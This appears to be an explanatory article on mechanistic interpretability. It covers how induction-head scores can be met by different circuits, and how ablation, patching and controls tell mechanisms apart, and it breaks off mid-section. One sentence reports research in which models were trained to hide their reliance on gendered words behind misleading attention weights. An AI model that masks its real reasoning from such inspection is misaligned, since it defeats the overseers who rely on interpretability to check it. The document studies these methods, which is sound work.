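# When an interpretability metric is satisfied by a different circuit: telling mechanisms from scores

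## Heads, circuits and the two meanings of "induction head"

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a trained neural network's weights and activations to try to work out how it computes its outputs. They look for a mechanism, which is the series of steps by which the network turns input into output, stated so that someone could test each step. A circuit is the set of components and connections that researchers propose as carrying out the mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats a circuit as part of the network's computational graph, with components as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges.

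Tracing a circuit is slow, and the largest language models have billions or trillions of parameters. Researchers therefore often measure a proxy metric instead, a number they take as a sign of the mechanism. But a different circuit can produce the same number. The best-studied case is the induction head, a component that helps a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers have defined the term in two ways, by a circuit and by scores, and people often confuse the two.

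### How a transformer moves information

Language models such as GPT-3 are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next. Between input and output, the model keeps one long vector for each position in the text. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer adds something to it. This running total is called the residual stream.

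*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Components read from it and write to it, and whatever one component writes stays there unless a later one deletes it. The vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so two components can write to separate subspaces without disturbing each other. The vector at one position can therefore carry information about other positions, which is essential for induction.

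Attention heads do the moving between positions. (The other main component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately.) A head has two parts, and a little notation makes the division clear. Let xᵢ be the residual-stream vector at position i. The QK part, named for "query" and "key", gives each earlier position j an attention score:

score(i, j) = xᵢ · M xⱼ

Here M is a matrix of learned weights, and the formula leaves out a scaling constant. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to one. The OV part, for "output" and "value", then adds this to position i:

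Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ C xⱼ

where C is a second learned matrix. So M settles where the head looks, and C settles what it brings back and how that affects the prediction. An attention pattern on its own shows only the first of these.

In a model with a single attention layer, the vector at each position holds only the token there and perhaps its position. Elhage and colleagues show that such a model can do little more than adjust the odds of three-token patterns, raising or lowering the odds of C when A appeared somewhere earlier and B is the current token. Even this allows a lot of copying, and by their summary statistic 10 of the 12 heads in one single-layer model were copying to a significant degree. Some of this copying looks much like induction. For example, a tokenizer may store " Ralph" with its leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". A head can learn to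 attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". The model then completes a name it has already processed, using only a learned association between particular tokens.

Heads in the second layer read a residual stream that the first layer has already written to. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. The earlier head's output can enter the later head's query (Q-composition), key (K-composition) or value (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves.

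### The induction circuit, step by step

Suppose the text so far is "Mr Dursley … Mrs Durs", and the tokenizer splits the surname into "Durs" and "ley". The next token should be "ley", which the induction circuit predicts using two heads.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it. At the first "ley" it attends to "Durs", and it writes the identity of that token into the residual stream at "ley", in a subspace of its own.
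2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, the second "Durs".
3. The same head computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at the first "ley" therefore encodes "Durs", and it matches the query. The head attends to "ley".
4. The OV part of the induction head reads the token at that position and raises its logit. The model predicts "ley".

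In step 3, the head does not have to attend to the earlier "Durs", because the previous-token head has shifted the information forward by one place.

The algebra is short. Write P for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. After the first layer, the vector at position j is xⱼ + P xⱼ₋₁, ignoring what other heads have added. Putting this into the key side of the score gives

score(i, j) = xᵢ · M xⱼ + xᵢ · M P xⱼ₋₁

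The second term compares the current token with the token at position j − 1. If the product MP pairs each token with itself, this term is large exactly when those two tokens are the same. A one-layer model has no such term, so the circuit needs two layers.

Elhage and colleagues worked this out from several kinds of evidence in a two-layer model with no MLPs. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, some second-layer heads attended to earlier instances of the token that was about to come. (*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a similar first step on a text that repeats "Dursley" three times, where one second-layer head attends to the last "ley".) One paragraph of a famous book is weak evidence, so they also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help there, but the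 heads still attended to earlier instances of the upcoming token.

They then checked the weights. If the theory is correct, MP should match tokens with themselves, and the OV part should make each token raise its own logit. Matrices that do this tend to have positive eigenvalues, which roughly correspond to groups of tokens that reinforce themselves. The suspected induction heads were at the extreme positive end for both parts. This is good evidence, but the eigenvalue test is itself a proxy. A matrix can have all positive eigenvalues and still lower the logit of some of the tokens it is supposedly copying, as the paper acknowledges.

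A correction made after publication showed that a software bug had hidden some of the composition in the model. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads rely on a further head that attends to the last several tokens. The paper describes the two-head circuit as the *minimal* way to build an induction head. Real heads can do more, even in the small model from which researchers got the idea.

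### One name, two definitions

The 2021 paper used "induction head" for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a follow-up from many of the same people, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) call this usage "a bit vague" and replace it. To test the larger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's improvement at prediction as it gets further into a text, they analysed 34 transformers. They defined an induction head by what it does because some of these models had many layers and MLPs, which make it much harder to read a mechanism off the weights.

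Under the new definition, a head counts as an induction head if it shows two properties, prefix matching and copying, on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Prefix matching means that the head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. Copying means that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Heads show both properties to varying degrees, and Olsson and colleagues report a continuum with a clear group of heads far above chance.

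This definition does not include a previous-token head, a key, a query or a second layer. It picks out behavioural induction heads, whatever produces their scores, whereas the 2021 account describes an induction circuit. A head in a working induction circuit will normally qualify as a behavioural induction head, but showing that a behavioural induction head belongs to such a circuit takes a separate argument. Olsson and colleagues knew this, and set out to show, rather than assume, that their heads match the mechanistic account in small models.

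Readers often confuse the two meanings of "induction head". They reason that because induction heads are a two-head circuit, and induction heads drive in-context learning in large models, a two-head circuit must drive in-context learning in large models. This doesn't follow, because the two premises use the term in different senses. The first comes from taking apart a two-layer model. The second is about heads that scored well on random tokens, and Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence for it as only medium and correlational, though they rate it as strong and causal for small attention-only models.

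Barez and colleagues' survey is careful, but it still blurs the line between the two meanings. It defines induction heads by their attention weights and their effect on the logits, crediting Elhage and colleagues with the discovery. Elsewhere it gives the "induction head circuit", two heads working together, as an example of a circuit and cites Olsson and colleagues for it. The survey does say that the mechanism gets more complex in larger models. But the "core principle" it says survives, that the model retrieves tokens by matching repeated subsequences, describes the behaviour and leaves out the previous-token head.

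The circuit is still a reasonable default guess for a high-scoring head in a large model. Elhage and colleagues reported that large models also form many induction heads, and that K-composition with a previous-token head is again the basic building block. But somebody has to check the guess for the head in question.

A second mistake is to assume that a head does the same thing on ordinary text as on random tokens. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined attention heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 across a broad range of text, and they explicitly call the induction score a proxy metric. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while heads in the middle layers matched more loosely. In a poem, one middle-layer head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", matching the rhyme rather than the token. The induction score misses this because it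 counts only exact token matches. Another head, which earlier work had identified as measuring the width of a line of text, also linked the two halves of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. A head's behavior on a task as narrow as repeated random tokens is therefore a poor guide to what else it does.

### What a high score is worth

Another mechanism can satisfy the induction score without unusual assumptions. In exercises published alongside the 2021 paper, Transformer Circuits Thread states that there are at least two algorithms for an induction head and asks the reader to build both by hand. The second is called "pointer arithmetic". At the second "Durs", a first-layer head attends to the earlier "Durs" and copies its position but not its content. A second-layer head shifts that position forward by one and uses the result as its query, so it attends to "ley" and copies it.

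In both cases, the second-layer head attends to the same token and its output raises the same logit. But almost everything upstream differs, because pointer arithmetic uses Q-composition and doesn't need a previous-token head.

The general point is simple. Suppose mechanism A would produce a high score. Observing a high score supports A over a rival B only to the extent that B would have been less likely to produce it. In terms of odds:

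odds of A after the test = odds of A before × (chance of a high score under A ÷ chance of a high score under B)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The following figures are invented for illustration. A is the induction circuit, which scores high 90% of the time and starts each row at even odds against one rival.

| Test | Rival mechanism | Chance that the rival scores high | Likelihood ratio | Probability of A afterwards |
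|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Head that copies plausible next tokens | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Repeated random tokens | Head that copies plausible next tokens | 3% | 30 | 97% |
| Repeated random tokens | Pointer arithmetic | 90% | 1 | 50% |

The first two rows show why Olsson and colleagues chose random tokens. They wanted to exclude a simple copying head that looks back for any token likely to come next, as in the "Ralph" example, and such a head has no useful information when the tokens are random. The test is excellent at excluding that kind of head, but even a high score averaged over many sequences is no evidence against pointer arithmetic.

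Knowledge of a model's architecture can help tell the two circuits apart where the score cannot. Pointer arithmetic needs position information that a head can copy from one place to another, and some designs, including the widely used rotary attention, do not put that information in the residual stream. *Induction heads illustrated*, a walkthrough of the circuit, adds that the pointer version seems to form less easily in any case. It also notes that transformers seem able to work out positions for themselves, so a model might rebuild the missing information, but it reports no known evidence that any model has built induction heads this way. For a rotary model, the starting odds should therefore favour the previous-token circuit quite heavily.

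### Intervening on a model

Researchers usually have to intervene on the model to distinguish mechanisms that get similar scores. One way is ablation, which means removing a component's output, or replacing it with something uninformative such as its average, to see what the model can no longer do. If ablating a previous-token head leaves induction intact, either the circuit does not run through that head or something else compensates for its loss.

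Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces an internal activation with the one recorded on a different input, and measures the change in the output. In the Dursley example, one could replace the previous-token head's output at the first "ley" with its output from a text where another name came before. If the model uses the induction circuit, the later head should lose its match and the logit of "ley" should fall, whereas the swap should make little difference if the model uses pointer arithmetic.

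A drop in performance is hard to interpret without a comparison, because damage to almost any part of a network may reduce its performance somewhat. A matched control resembles the tested component or input in everything except the property under test. For instance, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the ablation of a proposed circuit with the ablation of randomly chosen components of the same size.

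A positive control is a case where the researcher already knows that the mechanism is present, or that it is different. It guards against the opposite mistake, which is using a test too blunt to detect anything. The hand-built heads from the exercises would work well as controls. If a test gives the same result on the pointer-arithmetic version and the previous-token version, researchers can't use it to determine which of the two they have found in a trained model.

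## How attention-pattern scores work and what else satisfies them

To score an attention head, researchers run the model on a test sequence and record where the head attends. They then average the attention weights at the places where a head of the kind they want should be looking. Write a(i, j) for the attention weight that position i gives to position j. Take N random tokens and repeat them, which fills positions 1 to 2N. The prefix-matching score is

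(1 / (N − 1)) Σ a(i, i − N + 1), with i running from N + 1 to 2N − 1

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) uses this form with N = 1,000. Going back N positions from a token in the second copy leads to the same token in the first copy, and the "+ 1" moves to the token after it.

Two related scores average different entries. In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, N is 5 and the second B is at position 7:

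| Score | Entries it averages | Where the second B should attend |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching | a(i, i − N + 1), second copy | C, at position 3 |
| Duplicate-token | a(i, i − N), second copy | the first B, at position 2 |
| Previous-token | a(i, i − 1), whole sequence | A, at position 6 |

Each score is an average along one diagonal of the grid of attention weights. The formulas use only positions. Tokens affect the score only through the test sequence, which the researcher builds so that each token matches the one N places back. A head therefore gets a high prefix-matching score if it attends N − 1 places back, whatever mechanism causes this.

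The previous-token score doesn't need a repeated sequence. Olsson and colleagues compute it on text from the training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a study of which training examples cause heads to form, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) compute it on random tokens. On ordinary text, a head might attend to the previous word because the two words belong together, and using random tokens rules out that explanation.

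The 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues misstates its definition of prefix matching as attending to "previous tokens that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens". In A B … A, that describes the token before the first A, but induction needs B, the token after it. The paper's next sentence correctly describes the target as the token that induction would suggest comes next. According to the paper's change log, a September 2022 correction introduced the error by replacing "preceded by" with "followed by". Code that follows the current wording literally would average a(i, i − N − 1) and give a perfect induction head a score of zero. The published scores are almost certainly fine, because they correlate well with a separate measure, computed from the weights, that picks out the token after the match.

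Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 tokens four times and average the attention to the matching positions in all earlier copies. If each matching position counts as a separate entry, even a perfect head can't score above 0.5, because a token in the fourth copy, for example, has to split its attention among three targets. Bajaj and colleagues report a mean score of 0.54 for the base version of Mistral-7B, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and say that most heads score about the same. By their formula, a typical head would give about half its attention to one token out of more than a thousand. This is hard to reconcile with other researchers' finding that only a small group of heads score high, so Bajaj and colleagues may have rescaled their scores.

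### Scores for copying

The copying score covers a head's OV part, and it comes in two versions.

The logit version runs the head on 25 random tokens. Olsson and colleagues take what the head adds to the residual stream and convert it directly into effects on the logits, skipping all later layers. They subtract the mean effect and set negative values to zero, so that only raised logits count. Then they compute

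r = (rise in the logits of attended tokens) ÷ (rise in the logits of all tokens in the sample)

They give the range of r as 0 to 0.5 and rescale it to run from −1 to 1. A head that scores −1 raises only the logits of other tokens.

The eigenvalue version needs no test sequence. It takes the matrix that leads from an attended token, through the head's OV part, to the logits, and computes

Σ λ ÷ Σ |λ|

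where the λ are the matrix's eigenvalues. If they were 3, 2 and −1, the score would be 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. A matrix with only positive eigenvalues scores 1. In small attention-only models the two versions agree well.

Requiring copying as well as prefix matching excludes some heads. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores. These heads attend to the token that induction would predict but make the model less likely to output it.

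The same paper also scores prefix matching from the weights, which is closer to a test of the circuit. In the notation of the previous section, MP is the product that lets a later head compare the current token with the token before each candidate. The researchers compute this product for every earlier head, weight each one by that head's previous-token score, add them up, and take the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues). A large positive trace means that the head is set up to match identical tokens through previous-token heads. Pointer arithmetic should not by itself raise this score. But the score covers only the simplest of the many paths into a head, and the paper reports its agreement with the attention-based score only for small models.

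Researchers were debating whether attention weights explain a model's predictions well before anyone scored induction heads. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text classifiers built on recurrent networks and found that attention weights often correlated poorly with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that changing the weights for one input at a time proves little, because the model never learned those weights, and that whether attention counts as explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, then trained models to put very little attention on certain words, such as gendered ones, while still relying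 on them. Circuit researchers have partly addressed these problems by scoring what a head writes as well as where it attends, and by intervening on heads instead of only observing them.

Recent work provides some evidence that the OV part matters in practice. Chen and colleagues estimate how much each training example contributed to forming an induction head in small Pythia language models. Their method needs a numerical measure of "being an induction head", and they tried two: the prefix-matching score, which depends only on the QK part, and a full-head measure of how much the head directly raises the logit of the token that induction predicts. They then added extra copies of the top-ranked training examples and retrained. The examples chosen by the full-head measure strengthened the head more than those chosen by prefix matching. The paper's main experiments judge strength by the prefix-matching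 score. If this comparison did too, the result is odd, because choosing examples by that score raised it less than choosing them by the full-head measure. Either way, the heads learned more from the training data than which token to attend to.

### What random tokens leave in place

Using random tokens rules out explanations that depend on what the tokens are, such as a head that copies any plausible next word. Olsson and colleagues also leave out the most common and least common tokens, which heads may treat unusually. Any single sequence still contains some accidental associations. Bajaj and colleagues give the example of "blue" landing near "sky", and in a related experiment they averaged over 5,000 random orderings to remove such effects.

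None of this affects the layout. In a sequence of N tokens repeated in full, every match is at exactly the same distance.

A head that always puts all its attention 24 positions back and copies the token there never compares two tokens. When the repeated block is N = 25 tokens long, the prefix-matching target is also 24 positions back, so the head scores 1. With N = 40, the target is 39 positions back and the same head scores 0. Olsson and colleagues use blocks of exactly 25 tokens, so this head would score 1 on their test. It would also pass the copying test and so qualify as a behavioural induction head. Averaging over more random sequences with the same block length would not lower its score.

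Telling the two kinds of head apart requires varying the token match and the distance separately. One can start with 25 random tokens repeated once. Inserting 15 unrelated tokens between the copies moves the target from 24 to 39 positions back without changing the match. Replacing the second copy with fresh random tokens breaks the match but keeps the distances the same. In each case, one measures the attention to the position where the target is, or would have been.

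| | Offset kept (24 back) | Offset changed (39 back) |
|---|---|---|
| **Token match kept** | Content-matching head: high. Fixed-offset head: high. | Content-matching head: high. Fixed-offset head: low. |
| **Token match broken** | Content-matching head: low. Fixed-offset head: high. | Content-matching head: low. Fixed-offset head: low. |

The standard test is the top-left cell, where the predictions agree. The top-right and bottom-left cells distinguish the heads. The bottom-right cell is a baseline, because a head that scores well there is attending to that region for some other reason.

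Real heads won't match the table perfectly, because distance may affect even a content-matching head. The blog post *'Recency bias' in an induction head* describes tests on a two-layer attention-only model in which a token A appeared twice, followed by B the first time and C the second. When A came up again, the induction head attended to both B and C, but more to C if C was only a few positions away. The head's general bias towards recent tokens persisted when the author removed the position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. The author tentatively suggests that first-layer heads average over all preceding tokens, and that because an average of many unrelated vectors is shorter than an average of a few, the vector's length roughly indicates how far into the text it is.

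If a head's score falls somewhat when the target moves from 24 to 39 positions back, that isn't evidence of a positional shortcut. Testing many distances is better, because a fixed-offset head should score at only one distance, whereas recency bias should produce a gradual slope. Chen and colleagues do something close to this in their induction score by drawing the length of the repeated block at random from 8 to 20 tokens. A fixed-offset head could be right for only one of those 13 lengths, so it would average at most about 0.08. The scores they treat as noise early in training are around 0.1.

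How much should one worry about fixed-offset heads in an ordinary language model? Probably not very much. Natural text seldom repeats itself at one fixed distance, so training gives a model little reason to build one, although researchers have trained models into just such a positional shortcut by using sequences with a regular layout. There is also some direct evidence from models with rotary attention, in which the score between two tokens depends on their distance through a rotation. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, splits each head's attention score into a part G that ignores distance and a part P(Δ) that changes with the distance Δ. The measure is

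ρ = average over Δ of ‖P(Δ)‖² ÷ ‖G‖²

where ‖·‖ is the size of a matrix and Δ runs over 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If ρ is zero, the head's attention scores can't depend on any of those distances except through what is already in the residual stream. A fixed-offset head would need a substantial ρ.

Bento measured ρ and the induction score in four models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. Heads with higher induction scores tended to have lower ρ, with rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74. The ten best-scoring heads were all in the lowest 7% for ρ in TinyLlama-1.1B, but only in the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B. These results make it unlikely that the high scorers in these models are mostly fixed-offset heads, but they are weaker evidence about any individual head. Bento calls a low ρ necessary for induction, but correlations of this size can't support that claim.

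### Different heads that do match tokens

Pointer arithmetic gives the same results as the induction circuit in all four cells of the table. Because it matches tokens, it follows them when the distance changes and stops when the match is gone. A low ρ wouldn't rule it out either, because the position information reaches the second head through the residual stream, where ρ doesn't distinguish it from other content.

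Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, set out the two circuits in a way that makes the relationship easy to see. Both perform one comparison of positions and one comparison of tokens, but in the opposite order:

| | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit | Finds the position just before its own and passes on the token there | Finds the place where that token matches the current one |
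| Pointer arithmetic | Finds an earlier copy of the current token and passes on its position | Finds the place just after that position |

Pointer arithmetic starts with a duplicate-token head, so it would look unlikely in a model that had only previous-token heads. But GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers use for much of this work, has both kinds of head and adds position embeddings to the residual stream, so it has the parts for either circuit. Scoring its earlier layers therefore doesn't show which of these parts feed a particular induction head.

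Li and colleagues found that induction heads in GPT-2 also attend a little to the target's neighbours, more to those that come after the earlier match than to those before it. People show a similar bias when they recall a list of words. A well-known model of human memory reproduces this bias, and the researchers show that the model can be rewritten as a pointer-arithmetic head. The resemblance doesn't identify the circuit in GPT-2, because a head that uses a previous-token head could have attention of the same shape.

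Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 Small (heads 1 and 5 in layer 5, counting from zero) show that the ordinary score can hide a difference even between heads that everybody would call induction heads. Li and colleagues found that 5.1 had the highest prefix-matching score in the model. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) investigated why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same job. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's output into simpler features, and looked at the top ten features for each head. The features for 5.1 tended to need at least two matching tokens in a row, so the head would help to complete A B C … A B with C but did much less when only the B matched.

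Kissane and colleagues then checked this without the autoencoders. On random tokens, head 5.1 scored below 0.3 with a one-token matching prefix and above 0.7 with longer ones. Head 5.5 already scored 0.7 with the shortest prefix. They also took real examples of long-prefix induction from the training text and replaced the second-to-last token of the matching prefix, the A in the final A B, with a random token. This left the target, its distance and the match on B unchanged. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

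The standard test could not have shown this clean separation. When a whole block repeats, every token after the first in the second copy has at least two matching tokens behind it, so the test measures long-prefix induction almost exclusively. Head 5.1 got the top score even though it nearly stops working on short prefixes. A plain two-head circuit, in which the previous-token head passes on one token, wouldn't behave this way, so something must also carry information from further back.

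Longer prefixes matter in small models too. In a comment published with the 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, described replacing an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with a simple rule that attends to the first token and to exact one-token matches. The rule recovered about 65% of the performance lost by removing the head. Allowing two-token matches recovered another 10%.

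Other heads pass the induction test but do a different job on ordinary text. The best-known examples come from a task called indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary met for lunch, John handed the menu to" with "Mary". In the proposed circuit, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others pass that information to the end of the sentence, and name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. The last word, "to", never came directly before "Mary" in the sentence, so the name movers aren't matching a prefix here. Yet the LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads* reports that name movers 9.6 and 9.9 rank in the top 10% of the model's heads for both prefix matching and copying.

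Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are in the top 10% too, and in this task they help detect the repeated name. Later heads use their output, so their direct effect on the logits, which the copying score measures, isn't what matters. The post suggests that many heads do complicated things with natural text and fall back on induction when random tokens give them no use for those other behaviors. That is only a conjecture, but it fits Kissane and colleagues' estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small perform at least two tasks.

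A head's job can also change during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) studies heads that carry a function vector, a compact representation of a task. Researchers can extract this vector and add it to the model's computation to make the model perform the task without examples in the prompt. One such head in Pythia 6.9B had a high induction score early in training, but the score fell as the head took on its function-vector role. Anyone who scored the head only at the early stage would have misclassified it as an induction head.

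Scores can also err in the opposite direction. A comment under *some common confusion about induction heads* describes an experiment on GPT-2 Small that replaced the distant part of a head's input with text from an unrelated document and measured how much worse the model predicted. Some heads with low induction scores depended heavily on distant context. The commenter didn't know what these heads were doing. The heads might perform a form of induction that works only on natural text, or something else.

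Sometimes the test sequence causes a low score. Olsson and colleagues put a special start-of-sequence token at the front of their prefix-matching test because, without it, some heads that matched prefixes on real text scored unusually low. A likely reason is that attention weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing to match must still attend to some token. For example, head 5.1 attends mostly to the start token during the first copy of a repeated sequence.

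### "Bias heads"

The same problem arises with scores unrelated to copying. Several research groups have tried to find the attention heads responsible for social bias in language models, so that they could remove the bias by ablating those heads. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) tested one such method, DiffHeads, on two chat models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method uses questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. A response counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to. DiffHeads scores each head by how strongly its output lines up with a reference direction computed from the response, then selects heads that score high on unfair responses but not on fair ones.

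Alam suspected that the score reflected response length, because responses that name a group are shorter than those that decline to. To check, he computed a second set of head scores by comparing long responses with short ones, regardless of fairness. The two sets correlated at −0.950 on Qwen and −0.768 on Llama. Four further checks also supported the length explanation, and the evidence for it looked very strong at that point.

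But all the evidence was correlational, and in the data short responses were nearly always the unfair ones. So Alam put the same 60 questions to Qwen under four prompts, two of them new. One new prompt asked for a detailed answer and the other for a single short sentence, which supplied the missing long unfair and short fair responses. He kept the ten selected heads fixed. Across all the responses, the heads' score still correlated with length at −0.758. Within the four individual prompts, the correlations were −0.679, +0.224, −0.277 and −0.025.

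The paper treats the last of these figures, from the short-sentence prompt, as decisive, which seems too strong. Length explained only about 1% of the variation in the score there, but the responses averaged ten tokens and varied little in length, so we would expect a weak correlation even if length mattered. The ordering of the prompts is better evidence. After allowing for length and the fairness label, scores were high for the shortest responses (about 10 tokens) and the longest (about 384), but low for those in between (about 165). An effect that only rose or only fell with length could not produce this pattern. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation.

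The heads may be tracking group names rather than fairness. Under the labelling rule, a response is unfair only if it names one of the groups, and in the short-sentence responses the label and the presence of a group name coincided in 59 of 60 cases. Analysing those responses therefore cannot determine whether the score follows the label or the group name.

Alam also found that none of the selected sets of heads reduced unfairness when removed. Removing one set appeared to lower the rate by 0.127, but it had broken the model, leaving 31% of its output unclassifiable. As a positive control, he removed the heads that scored high on fair responses only. This reliably made the models stop declining to answer, with 21 responses changing from fair to unfair and none changing the other way, so the set-up could detect an effect of ablating ten heads. The study may still have missed a small benefit,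 because it used compressed versions of the models and only 60 questions, against 2,516 in the original work. For future work, Alam suggests keeping the prompt the same for fair and unfair responses, or comparing the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed list of answers.

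## How different circuits reach the same copying accuracy

A head score describes one component. The usual measure of how well the whole model copies is copying accuracy, the share of repeated tokens that it predicts correctly from the prompt. This measure counts correct predictions however the model produces them, including through heads that nobody has scored, so it is even less informative about mechanism than a head score. Two models can both reach 100% by different methods, and a single model can combine several.

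### Copying from the middle of the sequence

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, work out when training produces a model that copies by position and when it produces one that matches tokens. Their task is deliberately small. Each sequence contains a special trigger token twice, and after the second trigger the model has to predict the token that followed the first. Everything else is random filler:

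[ℓ₁ filler tokens] trigger, answer, [ℓ₂ filler tokens] trigger → answer

The second trigger is at position T = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + 3, and the answer is at position ℓ₁ + 2.

In the training data, the two gaps ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are always equal. If both are ℓ, then T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is at ℓ + 2, which equals (T + 1)/2. A model can therefore find the answer by roughly halving its own position, without comparing any tokens. This positional shortcut gets every training sequence right, as does an induction head. Unequal gaps separate them:

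| ℓ₁ | ℓ₂ | Second trigger | Answer | Shortcut copies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | position 9 | position 5 | position 5 |
| 1 | 5 | position 9 | position 3 | position 5 |
| 5 | 1 | position 9 | position 7 | position 5 |

All three sequences have the same length, so an unfamiliar length can't explain a model's failure on the last two rows.

This shortcut is harder to catch than a head that always attends a fixed distance back. The answer is ℓ + 1 places before the second trigger, so the distance changes with the gap, but the shortcut still finds the answer. Varying the distance exposes a positional rule only if the model can't compute the new distance from the layout.

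### What decides between the shortcut and the match

Kawata and colleagues analyse a transformer with a single attention layer. It needs no previous-token head because they design the embedding at each position to contain the position, the token there and the token before it. Their "induction head" is therefore only the matching half of the induction circuit.

Training in the theoretical model consists of one large gradient step on the output weights and then one on the attention weights. All the weights start at zero, which makes the result possible to calculate. Leaving out some cross terms, the attention weights end up holding two kinds of link:

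- A positional link makes position 2ℓ + 3 attend to position ℓ + 2 and its right-hand neighbour.
- A token link makes a trigger attend to any position whose previous token is that same trigger.

Training creates both a positional shortcut and a token match, and the stronger one determines what the model does when they disagree. A training sequence with gap ℓ strengthens each kind of link by roughly 1/ℓ, because attention starts out spread evenly and each position in a longer sequence gets a smaller share. Sequences with different gaps strengthen different positional links but the same token link, so varying the gaps weakens the shortcut without weakening the token match.

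The max-sum ratio measures this. If qₗ is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, then

R = largest value of (qₗ ÷ ℓ) ÷ sum of (qₗ ÷ ℓ) over all gaps

If every sequence has a gap of 10, the largest value is also the sum, and R = 1. If the gaps are uniform on 10 to 19, the qₗ cancel and

R = (1/10) ÷ (1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/19) ≈ 0.1 ÷ 0.719 ≈ 0.14

Gaps distributed uniformly from 1 to 10 take just as many different values, but R is about 0.34 because the shortest gap has so much weight.

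The number of different trigger tokens matters too. Each training sequence uses only one trigger, so with ten triggers each token link is strengthened a tenth as much. The positional links are strengthened just as much as before, because they don't depend on which trigger appears. The main theorem combines these two factors in two thresholds for R, both of order 1 ÷ (number of triggers). If R is below the lower threshold, the trained model answers correctly for every pair of gaps that fits within its maximum length. If R is above the upper one, the model fails on at least some sequences with unequal gaps. The result holds for unlimited training data and, with high probability, for a large enough finite sample.

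The theorem gives the scale of the thresholds without their constants, so we can't tell from it whether 0.14 is low enough for a particular number of triggers. It does show which data helps. When the gaps start at 1, R falls only with the logarithm of the range, so a model with many triggers would need an exponentially wide range. Starting from longer gaps works much better, but longer sequences take more compute. Kawata and colleagues show that if the threshold is exactly 1 ÷ (number of triggers), the compromise that needs the least compute makes each gap's frequency proportional to its length. With ten triggers, a gap of 10 would be ten times as common as a gap of 1, no gap would exceed 10, and R would be 0.1.

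Experiments with the one-layer model fit the theory. When the model was trained with two triggers and only a gap of 3, its attention weights contained a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a weaker token link. With gaps from 3 to 8, the token link dominated. Models were also trained on many ranges of gaps between 3 and 15, and each was tested on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps. Accuracy tended to rise as the range widened, and models with more triggers needed wider ranges.

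They also counted two specific mistakes. Some models produced the token at (T + 1)/2, as the shortcut predicts. Others produced the token where the answer would be for the shortest training gap, regardless of sequence length. Both mistakes became rarer as the range widened. These counts are better evidence than the fall in accuracy, because a model failing for an unrelated reason would not particularly tend to pick those two positions.

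The same pattern appeared, with a more gradual transition, in three-layer transformers that had MLPs, used a standard optimizer, and did not get the previous token in their embeddings. Kawata and colleagues stopped training once accuracy passed 90% on new sequences with equal gaps, so copying accuracy on familiar data could hardly have distinguished the models. The models still differed widely on sequences with unequal gaps.

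The three-layer models could have succeeded on unequal gaps by using pointer arithmetic rather than an induction circuit, since they had explicit position information and enough layers to do so. The theory also depends on absolute positions, and Kawata and colleagues leave open which shortcuts can arise with the relative encodings that most current language models use.

### When position is the correct method

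In the trigger task, token matching is correct and position is the shortcut. Exact copying of a long string reverses this.

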